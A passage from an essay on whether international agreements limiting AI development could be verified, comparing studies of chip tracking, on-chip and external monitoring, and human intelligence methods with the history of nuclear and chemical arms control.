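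Some also make the remaining kind of claim, that the other side will never let inspectors in. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it in second place for good, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Some in China do suspect that the aim is to keep it behind. Forlini quotes a professor in Hong Kong who called Amodei's essay an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead". But Singer thinks Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

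Forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. Western officials judged Soviet policy correctly until about 1985, and were then surprised. By 2026 China had rejected a slowdown proposed by American companies, but that is different from refusing inspectors under a treaty the Chinese government wanted.

### What the studies found

In a 2023 comparison with nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker concluded that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI development to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed before. Researchers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and states would have to set up an initial, incomplete system that they could tighten quickly if the political will arose. The study is now partly out of date, because Baker wrote it before companies began to sell models that gain much of their ability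 by working longer on an answer.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments strongly want an agreement and that a rich and capable state might try to break it. It examines three tasks: finding out where AI chips are, checking that known chips are not doing a forbidden training run, and confirming that a test result belongs to the right model.

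The first of these tasks is the most advanced. International inspectors could start visiting data centres at once, count the chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow the chips from the factory, because hidden data centres may be hard to find and only a few companies make the chips. Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. Some methods require a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". They think engineers could design and test one promising type of device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but that the great majority of methods need years of research.

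They nevertheless concluded that states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, because access can often replace technology. An inspector in the building can establish some things that no remote sensor can yet. Verification then depends less on technology and more on what governments will accept. If they want an agreement before the instruments are ready, they have to accept more visits and expose more secrets, the concessions that past governments resisted most.

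Harack and colleagues rated several types of agreement under four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers will be able to spread training over many data centres with little loss, so verification has to cover small sites as well as large ones. They also assumed that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work.

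| Type of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the giver can tolerate possible misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

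The agreements that they consider verifiable today involve states sharing or pooling things. None would restrain AI development, which is what the September proposals were about. For rules on data centres, Harack and colleagues expect satellites and spies to reveal only the broad outline of what another state is doing, so most of the evidence would have to come from equipment installed with that state's consent. The early missile treaties were easier to begin verifying because each side could count the other's launchers from space without its consent.

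The yes in the last column depends on a "serious effort" being made. Five years from the report's publication is 2030, and Singer's remark in September 2026 that the science was nascent suggests that the effort had made little progress.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the technology. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. To verify a rule, states would have to confirm that a country has described its declared activities accurately and that it has no undeclared ones, at either known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six largely independent ways to collect evidence. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate devices that monitor the chips from outside. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing,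 staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

The methods that rely on people need little new technology and have precedents in earlier agreements, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the tools do not exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. In their summary, they write only that states could "eventually" verify compliance, without giving a date.

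The value of six methods depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each method has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If all six are independent, a violation would go undetected about 1.6 per cent of the time. If only the three that rely on people are available, that rises to 12.5 per cent. Those three may also tend to fail together, because a government that frightens whistleblowers into silence also frightens the people whom inspectors interview. In that case, the figure could approach 50 per cent.

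The studies agree closely, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the same people worked on them. Aaron Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the six-method study, and Mauricio Baker led the six-method study after writing the nuclear comparison. The studies are also forecasts about equipment that nobody has tried against a real opponent. Early forecasts about nuclear verification erred in both directions. The Geneva experts expected too much of their monitoring system, and the first theorists of muffled explosions overestimated how well muffling would hide a test.

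### A limit without a physical measure

The best argument against the nuclear comparison is that there is no agreed physical measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Inspectors may disagree about the yield of a nuclear test or the range of a missile, but both are physical quantities with a fairly clear connection to the harm. Compute, perplexity and test scores are only indirect measures of a model's danger, and in September 2026 there was no agreed answer to Leicht's question about what should count as slower development.

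The optimists accept much of this. Baker and colleagues treat whether a technical rule would serve its purpose as a separate problem from verifying that states obey it. Scher and Thiergart used a limit on compute as an example because AI safety was too poorly understood for a better one. They also warned that the science of testing models was at an early stage, so many important properties might remain unverifiable even after engineers had solved the security problems. The claim that nobody can verify a model's safety is therefore much better supported than the claim that nobody can verify how much compute went into it.

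Past treaties offer only a partial answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has no physical line between what it allows and what it bans, and inspectors have worked with its definition by purpose for almost three decades. But a rule about purpose would be of little use against the AI systems Amodei fears, which do harm nobody intended, whereas a poison harms people when somebody decides to use it.

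The SALT agreements are a closer parallel to the problem of cheaper training. Both sides kept to the limits on missile launchers while fitting more warheads to each missile, so the launcher count stayed accurate but became a worse measure of nuclear strength. Negotiators eventually dealt with this by counting warheads in the 1991 START treaty, almost 20 years after the first SALT agreements. AI negotiators would probably have to revise their limits much more often.

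Daley also objects to the comparison because the countries' motives may differ. Some of the nuclear treaties worked partly because both superpowers had accepted that neither could win an arms race or survive a war. If the first country to build a much more powerful AI could keep its lead permanently, it would have no such reason for restraint, and monitoring would mostly help its rival. Daley thinks the case for monitoring is strongest if neither side expects a small lead to last. He would then start with something more modest than a cap on AI: each country would give notice of its large training runs and let the other check that the notice is accurate. Even this would need the cooperation of other states that host chips.

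The Soviet Union refused Open Skies while it was far behind in nuclear arms, which offers some precedent for at least the weaker side's attitude. Salib's prediction about China follows the same logic. This reasoning counts against an early agreement if China is well behind, and less so if the gap is closing.

The role of private companies also has a precedent in chemical arms control. Nuclear weapons programmes belonged to governments, whereas most advanced AI comes from companies with customers and trade secrets. Chemical companies had those too, and the large ones came to support inspection, partly to protect their exports. But a chemical inspector can often do the job without learning a plant's most valuable process. An AI company's most valuable process is the training run that inspectors need to check, so the company may find it harder to protect its secrets without also hiding the evidence.

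Daley's point that AI can itself be used as an instrument has no real precedent in arms control. Better AI can help analysts notice a forbidden training run, much as President Trump hoped it would help detect germ weapons. But it can also help a cheater hide a run, or help a monitor extract secrets from harmless data. Advances in nuclear bombs did not improve seismometers or make it easier to spy on the bombs' builders. Daley therefore wants companies, chip makers and independent scientists to start testing methods together in short cycles, before governments take fixed positions. Scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but over two decades.

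Recursive self-improvement is also new to arms control, since missiles do not help design their successors. If AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI, violations may become important sooner, while inspectors are still working out how to detect them. Amodei's proposed legislation would include "speed limits" for this reason. Checking compliance would require inspectors to measure how fast a company is improving its models and how much of that work it has handed over to AI, which arms inspectors have never had to do.
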